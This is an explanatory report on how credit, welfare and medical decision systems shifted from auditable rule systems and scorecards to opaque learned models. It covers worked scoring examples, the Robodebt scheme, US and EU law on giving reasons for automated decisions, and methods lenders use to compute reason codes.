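# When industries replaced auditable rule systems with opaque learned models

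## What rule systems, scorecards and learned models let an auditor check

Since the 1950s, lenders, card issuers, hospitals and industrial plant operators have handed a growing share of their decisions to statistical models, and later to machine-learning models. These models may determine whether an applicant gets a loan, whether a card payment goes through or which patient a nurse sees first. Outsiders usually cannot follow how a model reached its output, and often the organisation using it cannot either. Regulators, auditors and courts have responded with controls. For example, lenders must give reasons for a refusal, and some medical software needs approval before sale. How well a control works depends a good deal on what outsiders can check in the software.

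The software comes in three main kinds. A rule system follows conditions that people wrote, such as "refuse if income is below 20,000". A scorecard is a statistical model that gives points for each fact about a case and adds them up. A learned model has internal settings that an algorithm fits to data, and in these industries it is usually a neural network or a large set of decision trees. A scorecard's points usually come from data too, but unlike a learned model, a scorecard is short enough for a person to read in full on one page.

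In consumer lending, scorecards were easier to inspect than the underwriters' judgment they replaced. Before credit scoring, according to the US Federal Reserve, underwriters reviewed applications by hand and relied on their own experience, sometimes with the help of the lender's written rules, and different underwriters could weigh the same fact differently. Thomas, in *Consumer Credit Modelling* (2003), describes scoring as an attempt to improve those decisions and make them consistent, and only afterwards to automate them. An auditor who wanted to know why an underwriter had turned someone down had to ask the underwriter.

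### A scorecard worked by hand

An auditor wants to do roughly four things with a decision system: read its logic, trace one case through it, predict what a change would do, and find out who wrote a given rule. A small rule system allows all four. The income rule above is a readable line of text. An applicant with 19,000 fails it, raising the limit to 22,000 would also exclude everyone between the old limit and the new one, and the change log, if there is one, shows who set the limit. When thousands of rules override one another, an auditor can still trace a case but will find it hard to predict the effect of a change.

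Here is an invented scorecard for a small loan, with a cut-off of 90 points.

| Fact | Fewest points | Middle band | Most points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time at address | under 1 year: 10 | 1 to 5 years: 20 | longer: 35 |
| Card use, as a share of the limit | above 75%: 5 | 30 to 75%: 25 | below 30%: 45 |
| Late payments | two or more: 0 | one: 20 | none: 60 |

An applicant with three years at the address, 80% card use and no late payments scores 20 + 5 + 60 = 85, and the lender refuses. The table also shows that either 70% card use, which would raise the score to 105, or six years at the address, which would raise it to 100, would have changed the decision. The applicant lost 40 points on card use compared with the best band. Lenders turn gaps like this into reason codes, which are short statements of the main factors behind a score.

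The auditor can also list every possible case, since three facts with three bands each make only 27 combinations. Eight of them pass. An applicant with no late payments passes unless card use is above 75% and the time at the address is five years or less. An applicant with one late payment passes only with more than five years at the address and card use below 30%. An applicant with two late payments always fails, because the other two facts add up to at most 80 points, which is below the cut-off. Nobody wrote that last rule down, but the auditor can work it out from the points by hand. Lowering the cut-off to 85 would let in two more combinations, including our applicant's.

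Finding the author is harder than in a rule system. The points typically come from logistic regression, by Thomas's account the most common method in 2003. If p is the chance that an applicant repays, the method assumes

log(p / (1 − p)) = w₀ + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₘxₘ

where each x is a fact about the applicant and each w a weight. An algorithm picks the weights that best fit the record of past borrowers, and the lender rescales them into round points. So no person decided that a long stay at one address is worth 35. People did choose the list of facts, the bands, the past borrowers and the cut-off, which lenders set partly by judgement. They made no attempt at a causal model, Thomas writes; any fact that improved the prediction was a candidate. An auditor who asks why the address counts at all will learn that it predicted repayment, and nothing else.

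A scorecard's table gives the exact effect of removing a characteristic only if the other weights stay fixed, but a lender would normally re-estimate them. For its *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring* (2007), the Federal Reserve built its own scoring model, dropped one characteristic at a time and re-estimated the weights. For most groups of people, the mean score moved by a point or less, even when the dropped characteristic was a strong predictor, because the remaining characteristics overlapped with it. The exception was the average age of a person's accounts, on the scorecard for clean credit files. Dropping it raised mean scores by 5.4 points for people under 30 and by 6.7 for recent immigrants.

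### Why a network has no such table

A scorecard is readable because it only adds. Moving from 80% card use to 50% is worth 20 points to everybody, whatever else is true of them. A neural network gives that up. It consists of units, each of which takes a weighted sum of its inputs and passes on a result, in a common design the sum itself if it is positive and zero otherwise. Take an invented network with just two units:

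A = max(0, card use − 10 × years at address)

B = max(0, card use + 30 × late payments − 90)

score = 120 − A − B

with card use in per cent. Three applicants cut their card use from 80% to 50%:

| Applicant | Score at 80% | Score at 50% | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years at address, no late payments | 70 | 100 | 30 |
| 9 years at address, no late payments | 120 | 120 | 0 |
| 3 years at address, one late payment | 50 | 100 | 50 |

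No single number is right for the card-use row, because the same change in card use is worth 30 points, nothing or 50, depending on the other facts.

A patient reader can still work out what a network with two units does. Each unit is either on or off for a given applicant, so applicants fall into at most four groups, and within each group the network behaves like a simple weighted sum. But twenty units that use the same three facts can produce up to 1,351 groups, and forty units that use forty facts can produce 2⁴⁰, more than a trillion. Networks in commercial use are often far bigger.

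A model can include interactions between facts and still be readable. In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), Caruana, Lou and colleagues fitted a model to the records of 14,199 pneumonia patients. The model gave each of 46 facts its own curve, then added terms for pairs of facts, each of which a doctor can view as a heat map. It used ten of the 1,035 possible pairs, so the whole model fits in 56 pictures, and an expert who distrusts one can redraw or remove it. This is an interpretable model, a learned model whose whole calculation a person can read and edit. A model becomes unreadable when dozens of facts interact at once, because nobody can draw that interaction.

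An auditor with full access to a large network can still reproduce its arithmetic for one case exactly, but the intermediate values don't correspond to anything anyone has named. To predict the effect of a change, the auditor has to alter the case and rerun the model, and the result holds only for that case. Nobody wrote the weights, but the auditor can ask who chose the training data and who decided what the model should predict, which are often more useful questions.

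### Three reasons why a model is opaque

A model is opaque to a person who cannot find out why it gave an output, so the same model can be opaque to one person and clear to another. In *How the Machine "Thinks"* (2016), the sociologist Jenna Burrell distinguished three sources of opacity, which need different remedies: secrecy, lack of technical skill, and complexity.

Even a very simple model can be opaque if it is kept secret. The Epic Sepsis Model, a hospital alarm whose formula is little more than a weighted sum, was opaque to outsiders mainly because its maker kept it private. Disclosing a formula to the public, or to an inspector who has promised confidentiality, solves this problem but doesn't help readers who lack the skill to use it. Most loan applicants and a fair number of judges couldn't follow the regression formula above without training or an expert who works for them. Some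 models are so complex that even people who have the code and data, and know the mathematics, cannot turn the calculation into steps that match human reasoning. The options then are to use a simpler model, limit what the model may decide, or judge it by its results.

A bank's neural network may be opaque to a rejected applicant for all three reasons, but to the bank's own modellers for only the last. Forcing the bank by law to publish the weights would not help either group much.

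### Judging a model by its results

The most common measure of results is the AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Suppose a model scores seven borrowers' risk from 0 to 100. The two who later defaulted had scores of 90 and 40, and the five who repaid had scores of 70, 50, 30, 20 and 10. The defaulter at 90 ranks above all five repayers and the defaulter at 40 ranks above three, so the model ranks the defaulter higher in eight of the ten possible pairs, and the AUC is 0.8. Lenders often quote the Gini coefficient instead, which is twice the AUC minus one, or 0.6 here.

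The model's AUC is 0.8 whatever the cut-off, but whoever uses the model has to pick one. If the lender flags everyone at 40 or above, it catches both defaulters but also flags two people who would have repaid, which are false alarms. If it flags only those above 60, it raises one false alarm and misses one defaulter.

The rarity of the illness matters even more. If 10 patients in 1,000 are about to become seriously ill, and a model flags 8 of them along with a tenth of the other 990, staff get 107 alarms, of which only about one in thirteen is real. The same model would produce 80 real alarms and 90 false ones on a ward where 100 patients in 1,000 are about to become seriously ill. The AUC can be identical on the two wards, because it measures only how often the model scores a sick patient above a well one. A hospital that buys a model on AUC alone therefore doesn't know what share of its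 alarms will be false.

AUC can help show how much accuracy unreadable models gain over readable ones. On the pneumonia records, Caruana and colleagues report an AUC of 0.843 for logistic regression, 0.846 for random forests (a large set of decision trees) and 0.857 for their readable model with pairwise interactions. The readable model therefore ranks about 14 more pairs of patients correctly in every thousand than logistic regression does. In credit, Thomas describes a comparison of 17 methods on eight data sets in which six different methods came first at least once, including plain linear regression and neural networks. He reports the received wisdom that the choice of method matters less than a timely and error-free sample. Neural networks have won by much wider margins on other data, so auditors need to measure the gain in each case. They also need to measure it again later, because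 Thomas puts the life of a scorecard at three to five years at most, as borrowers and their behaviour drift away from the sample.

### Robodebt, a readable rule that passed inspection

Even when people can read a system, they may not check it properly. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from about July 2015 to November 2019, used no learned model. It demanded repayment of welfare benefits from people whose declared income seemed too low. The royal commission into the scheme described the automation as "a system of business rules" and as extremely rigid, according to iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*.

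The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) explains the system's simple arithmetic. The system took a person's annual pay from tax records, spread it evenly over 26 fortnights, and compared each share with what the person had declared for that fortnight. If the share was larger, the person had to prove that the declaration was right or face a debt. For example, a person might earn 26,000 dollars from July to December, at 2,000 a fortnight, then lose the job and claim benefit from January to June, truthfully declaring no income. Averaging would assign 1,000 dollars to every fortnight of the year, including the thirteen in which the person earned nothing.

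Australian law tied the benefit to what a person actually earned in each fortnight, so the averaged figure was the wrong quantity to use. The department had long compared tax records with declarations, but only to choose files for human review. Officers did about 20,000 of these reviews a year, according to the royal commission's overview in the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), and contacted the recipient and, where necessary, the employers. Robodebt was meant to process 866,857 discrepancies from three financial years with as little staff involvement as possible. By late January 2017, averaging had produced debts for 99,404 people, 76% of those who had gone through the online version.

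Government lawyers read the rule in late 2014 and advised that averaging might not be consistent with the legislation. The proposal that went to Cabinet a few months later did not mention averaging and claimed that the way of assessing income would not change. In 2017 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government agencies, examined the business rules and concluded that they "accurately capture[d] the legislative and policy requirements". Ministers then cited the Ombudsman's report as proof that the scheme was lawful. The Ombudsman had seen the 2014 advice, but officials had attached a false explanation of why it no longer applied, and the National Anti-Corruption Commission has since found that one of them misled the Ombudsman intentionally. Members of the appeals tribunal also saw the flaw and set debts aside. The department reworked those cases but otherwise ignored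 the decisions, which the tribunal did not publish. The people told they owed money had the least information, because the notices did not explain the calculation.

The government stopped using averaging as the sole basis for debts only in November 2019, after its Solicitor-General had advised that averaging alone could not establish a debt. Justice Beach (2026) wrote in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* that the government had unlawfully asserted debts of at least 1.763 billion Australian dollars against about 433,000 people, and that about 381,000 of them had paid back some 751 million. He approved a further 475 million in compensation, and Services Australia expects the fixed payments to be made between October 2026 and March 2027 (*New robodebt class action settlement*).

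In Burrell's terms, secrecy made the scheme opaque to recipients, but it was not opaque to the department. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that agencies make their business rules and algorithms available to independent experts, and that the government consider a body with the power to monitor and audit automated decisions. Publishing the rules would have given recipients and their lawyers a fair chance of spotting the error years earlier. But the Ombudsman already had the rules in 2017. The office lacked an honest account of the legal advice and the resolve to test the rules against the statute, so the proposed audit body comes closer to addressing what went wrong.

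## Credit scoring: how the law answered statistical lending

Lenders in the United States have had to give reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s, whereas people who received Robodebt notices could not see how the government had worked out their debts. Congress imposed this duty on lenders while they were replacing loan officers' judgment with scorecards, and regulators then had to decide what counts as a reason when the decision depends on a sum of points.

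### Scorecards replace the loan officer

Bill Fair, an engineer, and Earl Isaac, a mathematician, founded the company Fair Isaac in California in 1956 and soon began selling scorecards to lenders. *What Lenders See* (Poon, 2012) tells the company's history from archives and interviews with former employees. Fair Isaac custom-made the early scorecards for each lender. It collected old applications from the lender's credit offices, hired housewives to turn the paper files into data, and did the computing itself. The lender received a table of points that a clerk could add up by hand.

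Head offices had always found it hard to steer the judgement of loan officers in distant branches. With a scorecard, an executive could set one cut-off for every branch and lower it when the firm wanted more customers. Poon treats this control as a large part of the scorecard's appeal. Scorecards also appealed to lenders because their margins were thin and the cost of processing applications was reducing them. Some lenders used the score alone to decide clear cases but still had loan officers decide those near the cut-off, an arrangement federal rules still provide for.

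A custom scorecard reflected one lender's past customers. In the late 1980s, Fair Isaac began calculating scores from the files of credit bureaus, companies that collect repayment records from many lenders. These FICO scores became the industry standard, and the government-sponsored companies that buy American mortgages adopted them in 1995. Borrowers could not look up their own scores. According to Poon, the public learned about the scores from mortgage brokers, who blamed FICO when they turned people down. California then passed legislation on the scores in 2000, federal regulation became a threat, and Fair Isaac opened a website where people could pay to see their scores. It advertised the site during the 2003 Super Bowl, almost fifteen years after bureau scores were introduced.

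### "Objective" and "arbitrary"

The National Commission on Consumer Finance endorsed credit scoring in 1972. Scoring also had critics, and Congress worried about arbitrary refusals. In *Discrimination in Screening of Credit Applicants*, the business scholar Noel Capon (1978) argued that a point system may be objective and still let creditors discriminate arbitrarily against individuals.

A scorecard can treat all tenants consistently and still penalize many who would repay. Suppose a lender's records show that 12% of tenants defaulted and 6% of homeowners did. The scorecard takes points from every tenant, although 88% of tenants repaid, and nobody has to explain why renting matters. A loan officer might distrust tenants too, but a tenant with large savings could try to persuade the officer. Savings affect the score only if they are one of the facts listed on the scorecard.

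Defenders of scoring could answer that loan officers also judged people by the groups they seemed to belong to, but less consistently and without measuring how often they were wrong. Similarly, the Federal Reserve argued in its *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring* that scoring probably makes decisions more consistent and so leaves less room for an applicant's race or sex to influence them. *Scoring and Modeling* (2024), a manual from the FDIC, a federal bank regulator, describes scoring as a fast, cheap and objective way to reach sound lending decisions, but adds that scores simplify and are at best approximate.

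Lenders argued that scoring reduced their losses. In a 2000 survey of the field, Lyn Thomas wrote that default rates fell by half or more at card issuers that adopted it. But this before-and-after comparison overstates the scorecard's effect if the issuers also began approving a smaller share of applicants. A fair comparison would hold the approval rate constant and test whether the scorecard or the loan officers picked better borrowers.

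### The duty to give reasons

Congress passed the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in 1974, mainly to stop lenders from discriminating against women. Amendments in 1976 extended it to race, colour, religion, national origin, age and income from public assistance, and protected people who had used their rights under consumer credit law. The amendments also required lenders to give reasons for refusing credit or worsening its terms.

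The Senate committee expected two benefits from making lenders explain their decisions, according to Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act*. Lenders would be less inclined to discriminate, and applicants would learn where they fell short, for instance that they had moved to the area too recently or already owed too much.

The Federal Reserve wrote Regulation B, which sets detailed rules under the Act, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) now administers it. Under the CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, a lender must tell the applicant its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. If it refuses, it must send a written adverse action notice that gives the specific principal reasons or offers to supply them on request. The regulation sets no number of reasons, but according to the official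 commentary, more than four are unlikely to help the applicant.

A lender may not explain a refusal just by saying that the applicant failed to reach the required score. The applicant from the invented scorecard scored 85 when the cut-off was 90. "You did not score enough points" would only repeat the decision, since it is true of everyone the lender refused. The applicant wouldn't know whether to pay down a card or wait a few years at the same address, and would have no cue to check for a mistake, such as the bureau recording someone else's card balance. For the same reason, lenders may not cite their "internal standards or policies".

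Here the notice could give "card use, as a share of the limit", where the applicant lost 40 of a possible 45 points. The reasons must describe facts that the lender scored, and must include every fact that was a principal reason. If the applicant passed the scorecard but a loan officer rejected the application, the reasons must come from what the officer reviewed. Under the commentary, lenders may identify the principal reasons in several ways, and the choice of method matters a great deal once the model is more complex than a table of points.

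In other respects the duty is light. A lender may write "length of residence" without saying whether the stay was too short, and need not explain why a fact counts. The commentary gives the example of "age of automobile", which a lender must disclose if it was a real reason, even if the applicant can't see how it relates to repayment. The CFPB's *Regulation B Sample Form* (2022) offers "type of occupation" as a model reason. Applicants who read that learn which fact counted against them, but not which occupations would have scored better. Congress had in effect given Capon half of what he wanted, since lenders had to disclose arbitrary-looking facts but could keep using them.

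The duty to give notice does not cover every refusal. When a card issuer declines a payment because the spending pattern suggests fraud, for example, the CFPB does not treat the refusal as adverse action, and the cardholder gets no notice.

The explanations that the committee hoped would deter discrimination can also fail to reveal it. A lender who wanted to keep out a particular group could score applicants on a trait common in that group and truthfully report that trait as the reason for refusal. Because each notice describes only one refusal, somebody would have to compare thousands of them to see a pattern.

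### What makes a scoring system "statistically sound"

The 1976 ban on age discrimination was a problem for scorecards because age helps predict repayment. Regulation B compromises by letting a lender use age as a predictive factor if the system is "empirically derived, demonstrably and statistically sound". A system must meet four conditions to qualify. Its data must compare creditworthy with uncreditworthy applicants from a reasonably recent period. Its purpose must be to judge creditworthiness for the lender's legitimate business. Its developers must use accepted statistical methods to build it and validate its predictions. The lender must revalidate it periodically and adjust it if it no longer predicts well.

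Even then, an applicant aged 62 or over must get at least as many points for age as the most favoured younger group. For example, if that group is people in their forties and they get 30 points, a 70-year-old must get at least 30. The system must not use any other protected characteristic.

A system that fails any of the four conditions is still legal, but Regulation B classes it as judgemental, the same class as a loan officer's judgement, and restricts how it may use age. A lender may buy a scorecard built on other lenders' customers, but must validate it on its own loans once it has enough of them. The regulation sets no timetable for rechecking a scorecard. The commentary suggests comparing the share of late payers in each band of scores, or checking whether recent applicants still resemble the people in the original sample.

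All four conditions concern prediction. None requires a plausible link between a fact and repayment, or a model that a person can read, so a large neural network could qualify as easily as a one-page scorecard. The conditions also don't specify who should validate the model. Bank supervisors later required validation by people independent of the developers.

### The Federal Reserve's 2007 study

By 2003 scoring was nearly universal, and Congress ordered a study of how it affected minorities and other protected groups. Hardly anyone had been able to study this before, because credit files record a date of birth but not race or sex, and federal law generally forbids lenders to ask about race or sex on applications for credit other than mortgages.

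The Federal Reserve's staff got round this by matching the credit records of 301,536 anonymous people with personal details held by the Social Security Administration. They had each person's record from both June 2003 and December 2004, so they could see who had fallen behind in between. They compared two commercial scores with their own model, described earlier, which used 19 of the 312 credit characteristics in the bureau's data.

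Higher scores went with fewer serious delinquencies in every group studied. But average scores differed a good deal between groups. Black and Hispanic people had lower average scores than white and Asian people, and people under 30 had lower average scores than older people. The scores were also slightly off for some groups. Black borrowers fell behind more often than other borrowers with the same score, while Asian borrowers, married people and recent immigrants did so less often. A lender relying on the score alone would therefore tend to underestimate the risk of lending to Black borrowers and overestimate it for the other three groups.

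The staff then asked whether any characteristic predicted default only because it stood in for race. In an invented example of how that can happen, 4% of the 1,000 people in group A default, as do 10% of the 1,000 people in group B. Within each group, people with a certain store card default at the same rate as people without it, but 20% of group A and 60% of group B have the card.

| | People | Defaults | Default rate |
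|---|---|---|---|
| With the card | 200 from A, 600 from B | 8 + 60 = 68 | 8.5% |
| Without the card | 800 from A, 400 from B | 32 + 40 = 72 | 6% |

A model fitted to all 2,000 people would take points away for the store card, but only because the card indicates group membership. A model fitted only to group A would give the card no weight, because the default rate in that group is 4% with or without it.

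When the staff refitted their model to people of a single race in this way, scores barely changed, so none of its characteristics was substantially acting as a stand-in for race. But when they refitted it to a single age group, scores fell for young people and recent immigrants and rose for older people. The staff traced this to the length of a person's credit history, which had led the ordinary model to score young people slightly too high. Removing that characteristic would have made the model less accurate, because it predicted default well even among people of the same age.

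This was a strong design for its time, and the proxy result is probably its most useful finding. But the staff had no data on wealth, employment or education, so they could not fully explain the gaps between groups. They also had to infer refusals from credit inquiries that led to no new account. The proxy result covers models with a couple of dozen inputs drawn from credit files. A learned model that combines hundreds of facts, some from outside those files, could reconstruct a person's race in many more ways, so someone would have to repeat the test for that model.

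The staff found little direct evidence of scoring's benefits because scoring had spread long before they studied it. Credit had become easier to get over the previous 25 years, and scoring had probably helped. No group had clearly gained more from scoring than the others.

### The effects test

A model can pass the Federal Reserve's proxy test and still turn down one group far more often than another. American law covers such cases under a separate doctrine, the effects test, also called disparate impact, which comes from employment law. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the Supreme Court ruled against an employer that required a high-school diploma or test scores for jobs that did not call for them. The requirements kept out Black workers, and the Court held that this was unlawful whatever the employer's intent. The Federal Reserve wrote the effects test into Regulation B in 1977, relying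 on congressional committee reports.

The test has three steps. First, does a neutral practice disproportionately harm a protected group? If so, does it meet a legitimate business need? If it does, could the lender meet that need about as well with less harm to the group?

Suppose a lender's model approves 70% of white applicants and 50% of Black applicants, and 4% of the approved borrowers default. The lender can cite the low default rate as its business need. An analyst then fits a second model that omits two of the first model's inputs. It approves 69% of white applicants and 58% of Black applicants, with the same default rate. At the third step of a disparate-impact case, the lender would struggle to justify keeping the first model.

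An analyst can make this argument without reading either model, using only the models' decisions, the repayment record and the applicants' race, so the effects test works on a neural network as well as on a scorecard. Race is the hardest of these to obtain. Outside mortgages, lenders mostly have to estimate it, typically from surnames and addresses, and the estimates are often wrong for individuals even when they are fairly accurate for large groups.

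The commentary to Regulation B once said that neutral factors in scoring systems could be challenged under this test. The CFPB deleted that sentence, along with the test, in a rule published on 22 April 2026 and effective on 21 July. The regulation now reads that the Act "does not provide that the 'effects test' applies". Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*, a law firm's analysis, counts roughly 64,500 public comments on the proposal, most of them opposed. The Bureau adopted it as proposed, acting on an April 2025 executive order that directed agencies to drop disparate impact. The Federal Trade Commission ended its enforcement of such claims in August 2026 (Berry, 2026, *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*).

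The Bureau bases its case on the wording of the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. When the Supreme Court recognised effects claims in housing and in age discrimination at work, it relied on phrases such as "otherwise adversely affect", which describe results. The Act has no such phrase. It forbids discrimination "on the basis of" race and the other characteristics, which the Bureau reads as a reference to the lender's intent.

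Opponents reply that Congress modelled the Act on *Griggs* and has amended it several times since 1977 without changing the effects test. The National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group that represents plaintiffs against the rule, sets out this view in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*. The history supports this view, but the missing phrase is a real weakness. The federal appeals court in Washington had already remarked on it in a case where it declined to decide whether the Act allows effects claims. No appeals court has definitively ruled out such claims, but none has issued a clear modern decision confirming them in every setting.

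Two lawsuits now challenge the Bureau's rule. The National Fair Housing Alliance and three others sued in Washington on 27 May 2026. Two of the plaintiffs, BLDS and SolasAI, are firms that test lenders' models for this kind of effect. The plaintiffs did not ask the judge to suspend the rule in the meantime, and written arguments run until 12 January 2027, according to the law blog Consumer Finance Monitor. The blog expects the case to reach the Supreme Court and thinks the conservative majority there may well side with the Bureau. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts housing group filed the second suit in Boston's federal district court on 29 October, according to Rouzer's (2026) announcement for NCLC, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*. As of early December, neither court had ruled.

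For now, a borrower's position depends on the kind of loan and the state. Mortgage applicants can still bring effects claims under the Fair Housing Act. Applicants for credit cards, car loans and personal loans need a state law, and NCLC lists California, Illinois, Massachusetts, New Jersey and New York among the states with strong ones. New York's financial regulator has written to remind lenders of the state's law. Mississippi has no credit discrimination statute, so someone refused a credit card there could win an effects claim only by persuading a court that the Bureau has misread the Equal Credit Opportunity Act.

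The rule still forbids disguised discrimination, where someone deliberately designs or applies a neutral criterion as a stand-in for race, such as a lender who picks a postcode because of who lives there. It fits learned models badly because an algorithm can combine several hundred facts into something that tracks race closely without anyone intending it, and that is not a violation under the new Regulation B.

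### What remains of the reasons rule

These changes have affected the duty to give reasons less. NCLC lists adverse action notices among the parts of Regulation B that the 2026 rule did not change. However, the guidance on how the duty applies to complex models is gone.

In 2021 Consumer Compliance Outlook, a Federal Reserve publication, noted that machine-learning models may rest on complicated relationships between facts, making specific reasons harder to state. The Bureau's informal advice at the time stressed flexibility, since a lender need not explain how or why a fact counted. The Bureau took a firmer line in a 2022 circular, telling lenders that they may not use a complex algorithm if it leaves them unable to give specific and accurate reasons. In another circular in 2023, it warned them against ticking the nearest item on the sample form when the real reason was something else.

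The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of unrelated documents (*Withdrawn Guidance*). The circulars had explained existing law and created no new duties, so lenders must still give applicants the same reasons as before. Regulation B requires those reasons to be specific and to accurately describe the factors scored, with no exception for models that are hard to explain. But if a lender argues that a rough approximation is good enough, there is no longer a federal document that explicitly says otherwise. Without the effects test, the notice giving these reasons is also Regulation B's main protection against unintentionally unfair models, and it is a weak one because each notice covers a single refusal.

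### Europe: who must explain the score

European law starts from data protection. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it affects them significantly. The right does not apply where the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the person has given explicit consent. Even then, people can usually insist that a human look at the case, and can contest the outcome.

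In many credit decisions, one company calculates the score and another refuses the loan. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on such a case in *SCHUFA* (C-634/21) on 7 December 2023. A bank had turned down an applicant after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit bureau. The applicant asked SCHUFA to explain the score. SCHUFA outlined its method but kept the facts it used and their weights secret, arguing that it only supplied information and the bank made the decision.

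The Court held that producing the score is an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the Court reasoned, the bureau would owe the applicant no explanation because it had not decided anything, and the bank could give none because it did not know how the bureau had arrived at the score.

In the official American sample letter, the lender tells the applicant that the credit bureau "played no part in our decision" and cannot supply specific reasons for it. SCHUFA argued almost exactly this position and lost. American applicants do get up to four key factors behind a bureau score, or five in some cases, but the lender has to send them, and under the commentary to Regulation B they don't replace the lender's own reasons.

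*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided on 27 February 2025, concerned what the explanation must contain. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract worth ten euros a month because of an automated credit assessment. The GDPR entitled the customer to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court ruled that the company must explain, concisely and intelligibly, which personal data it used and how it used them to reach the result. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step in the calculation would be enough. The Court suggested that a company could meet the requirement by telling people how far different data would have changed the outcome.

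For the applicant with 85 points, a European explanation could be "with card use of 70% instead of 80%, you would have passed". An American notice need only name card use. But American lenders must send the reasons, or an offer to provide them, with every refusal, while Europeans have to know that they can ask. The Austrian ruling also limits the defence of trade secrecy. A company that considers the information too sensitive must show it to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the applicant's interest in access. National law may not bypass this weighing by excluding all trade secrets from access.

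Both rulings depend on the decision being automated. If a bank employee seriously reviews each case and often departs from the score, Article 22 does not apply. How much weight a lender gives a score is a question of fact that outsiders will usually find hard to prove.

The EU's AI Act instead regulates the scoring system before anyone complains. It classes AI that assesses people's creditworthiness as high-risk, unless its purpose is to detect fraud. Providers of these systems will have to manage risks, check the quality of their training data, keep technical documentation and logs, design for human oversight, and reach an appropriate level of accuracy. People inside the company, and the authorities if they ask, should then be able to see how the system was built, which neither a Regulation B notice nor a GDPR request shows.

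These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation that the EU published on 24 July moved them to 2 December 2027. The law firm Cooley attributes the delay to unfinished technical standards, without which companies could not have known how to show that they complied. Systems lawfully on the market by the new date need not meet the duties until their design changes significantly. Scorecards become outdated within about five years, so most lenders will have to refit their models before long. The Act will apply to those models much later if regulators don't treat a refit as a significant design change.

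## How lenders compute reasons from a credit model

For both American notices and European explanations, a company must turn a score into a few stated facts about the applicant. With a scorecard, a clerk can do this on paper, although the result still depends on a choice the law leaves to the lender. Learned models need more complicated methods, and two reasonable methods can give different reasons for the same refusal.

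### Points below maximum

The standard method for scorecards, points below maximum, has four steps:

1. For each fact, take the most points anyone can get.
2. Subtract the points the applicant got.
3. Rank the gaps from largest to smallest.
4. Report the facts with the largest gaps, usually no more than four, as reason codes.

The applicant who scored 85 on the invented scorecard has gaps of 40 points for card use, 15 for time at the address and 0 for late payments, so card use is the first reason.

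A lender can also measure the gaps from a different baseline. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) cites two examples from the official commentary to Regulation B: the average for all applicants, and the average for those who scored at or slightly above the cut-off. Suppose that all applicants average 15 points for card use, 32 for address and 50 for late payments, and that the group at or just above the cut-off has equal numbers of people with each of the three combinations that score 95 or 100.

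| Baseline | Card use shortfall | Address shortfall | Late payments shortfall | First reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum points | 40 | 15 | 0 | Card use |
| Average of all applicants | 10 | 12 | −10 | Address |
| Average just above the cut-off | 20 | 7 | −13 | Card use |

Most applicants in this population use their cards heavily and have lived at the same address for years, so the short stay stands out more than the card use when the applicant is compared with the average. Both orders are valid. The perfect-score baseline shows where the applicant fell furthest short of a perfect score, while the average baseline shows where the applicant compared worst with everybody else. Both reasons would appear on the notice in this three-fact example, but if a model used fifty facts and the notice had room for four reasons, the choice of baseline could affect which ones the lender listed.

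### Constrained networks

The points-below-maximum method needs a best value for every fact, and a learned model may not have one. *Comparative Analysis of Machine Learning Credit Risk Model Interpretability* (McBurnett, Turner and colleagues) describes a neural network for predicting missed payments on subprime car loans in which a larger overdue amount raised the score. The overdue amount overlapped with other facts about missed payments, and training had produced a combination of weights that gave it the wrong sign. Reasons computed correctly from this network could encourage a borrower to owe more.

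A monotonic constraint prevents this. The builder decides in advance which direction is good for each fact, and the algorithm may choose only settings under which more of a good thing never lowers the score. For late payments, the condition is

score(L + 1 late payments, other facts) ≤ score(L late payments, other facts)

for every value of L and every combination of the other facts. In a network, one way to guarantee this is to control the signs of the weights along every path from the fact to the score. The two-unit network described earlier meets the condition. Both of its units rise with card use and the score subtracts both, so zero is the best card use for everyone, though the gain from reaching it still varies from person to person.

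McBurnett and colleagues conclude that unconstrained models gave nonsensical explanations in every case they examined. They work for Equifax, a credit bureau that sells a constrained network called NeuroDecision. They report that 99.79% of the reason codes from the unconstrained car-loan network differed in order or content from those of the constrained one. This figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because two different models can have different true reasons, and a change of order alone counts as a difference. The overdue-amount example is better evidence, since no lender could defend it.

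The constraint seems to reduce accuracy only slightly. On 45,000 customers of a European lender, a constrained network using 30 facts reached a Gini coefficient of 0.421, against 0.424 for an unconstrained set of decision trees using 80 facts. But the constraint also builds the developer's beliefs into the model. If both very low and very high values of some fact are risky, a model whose score can move in only one direction as that fact increases can't capture that pattern.

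### Stand-in models

A lender can also keep its complicated model and take the reasons from a simpler one, usually a logistic regression, fitted to produce similar scores from the same inputs.

McBurnett and colleagues at Equifax tested a stand-in for a constrained network with 30 inputs. For consumers the network scored at 400, the stand-in's scores ranged from 348 to 563. The two models' reasons differed in order or content for 95% of consumers. For one person, the network's first reason was the number of debts in collection, while the stand-in's was credit card use, which was not among the network's top four. Someone who paid down their cards on that advice might have gained very little. However, the team appears to have fitted the stand-in to the record of defaults rather than to the network's scores. A stand-in trained to copy the network would probably have matched it better.

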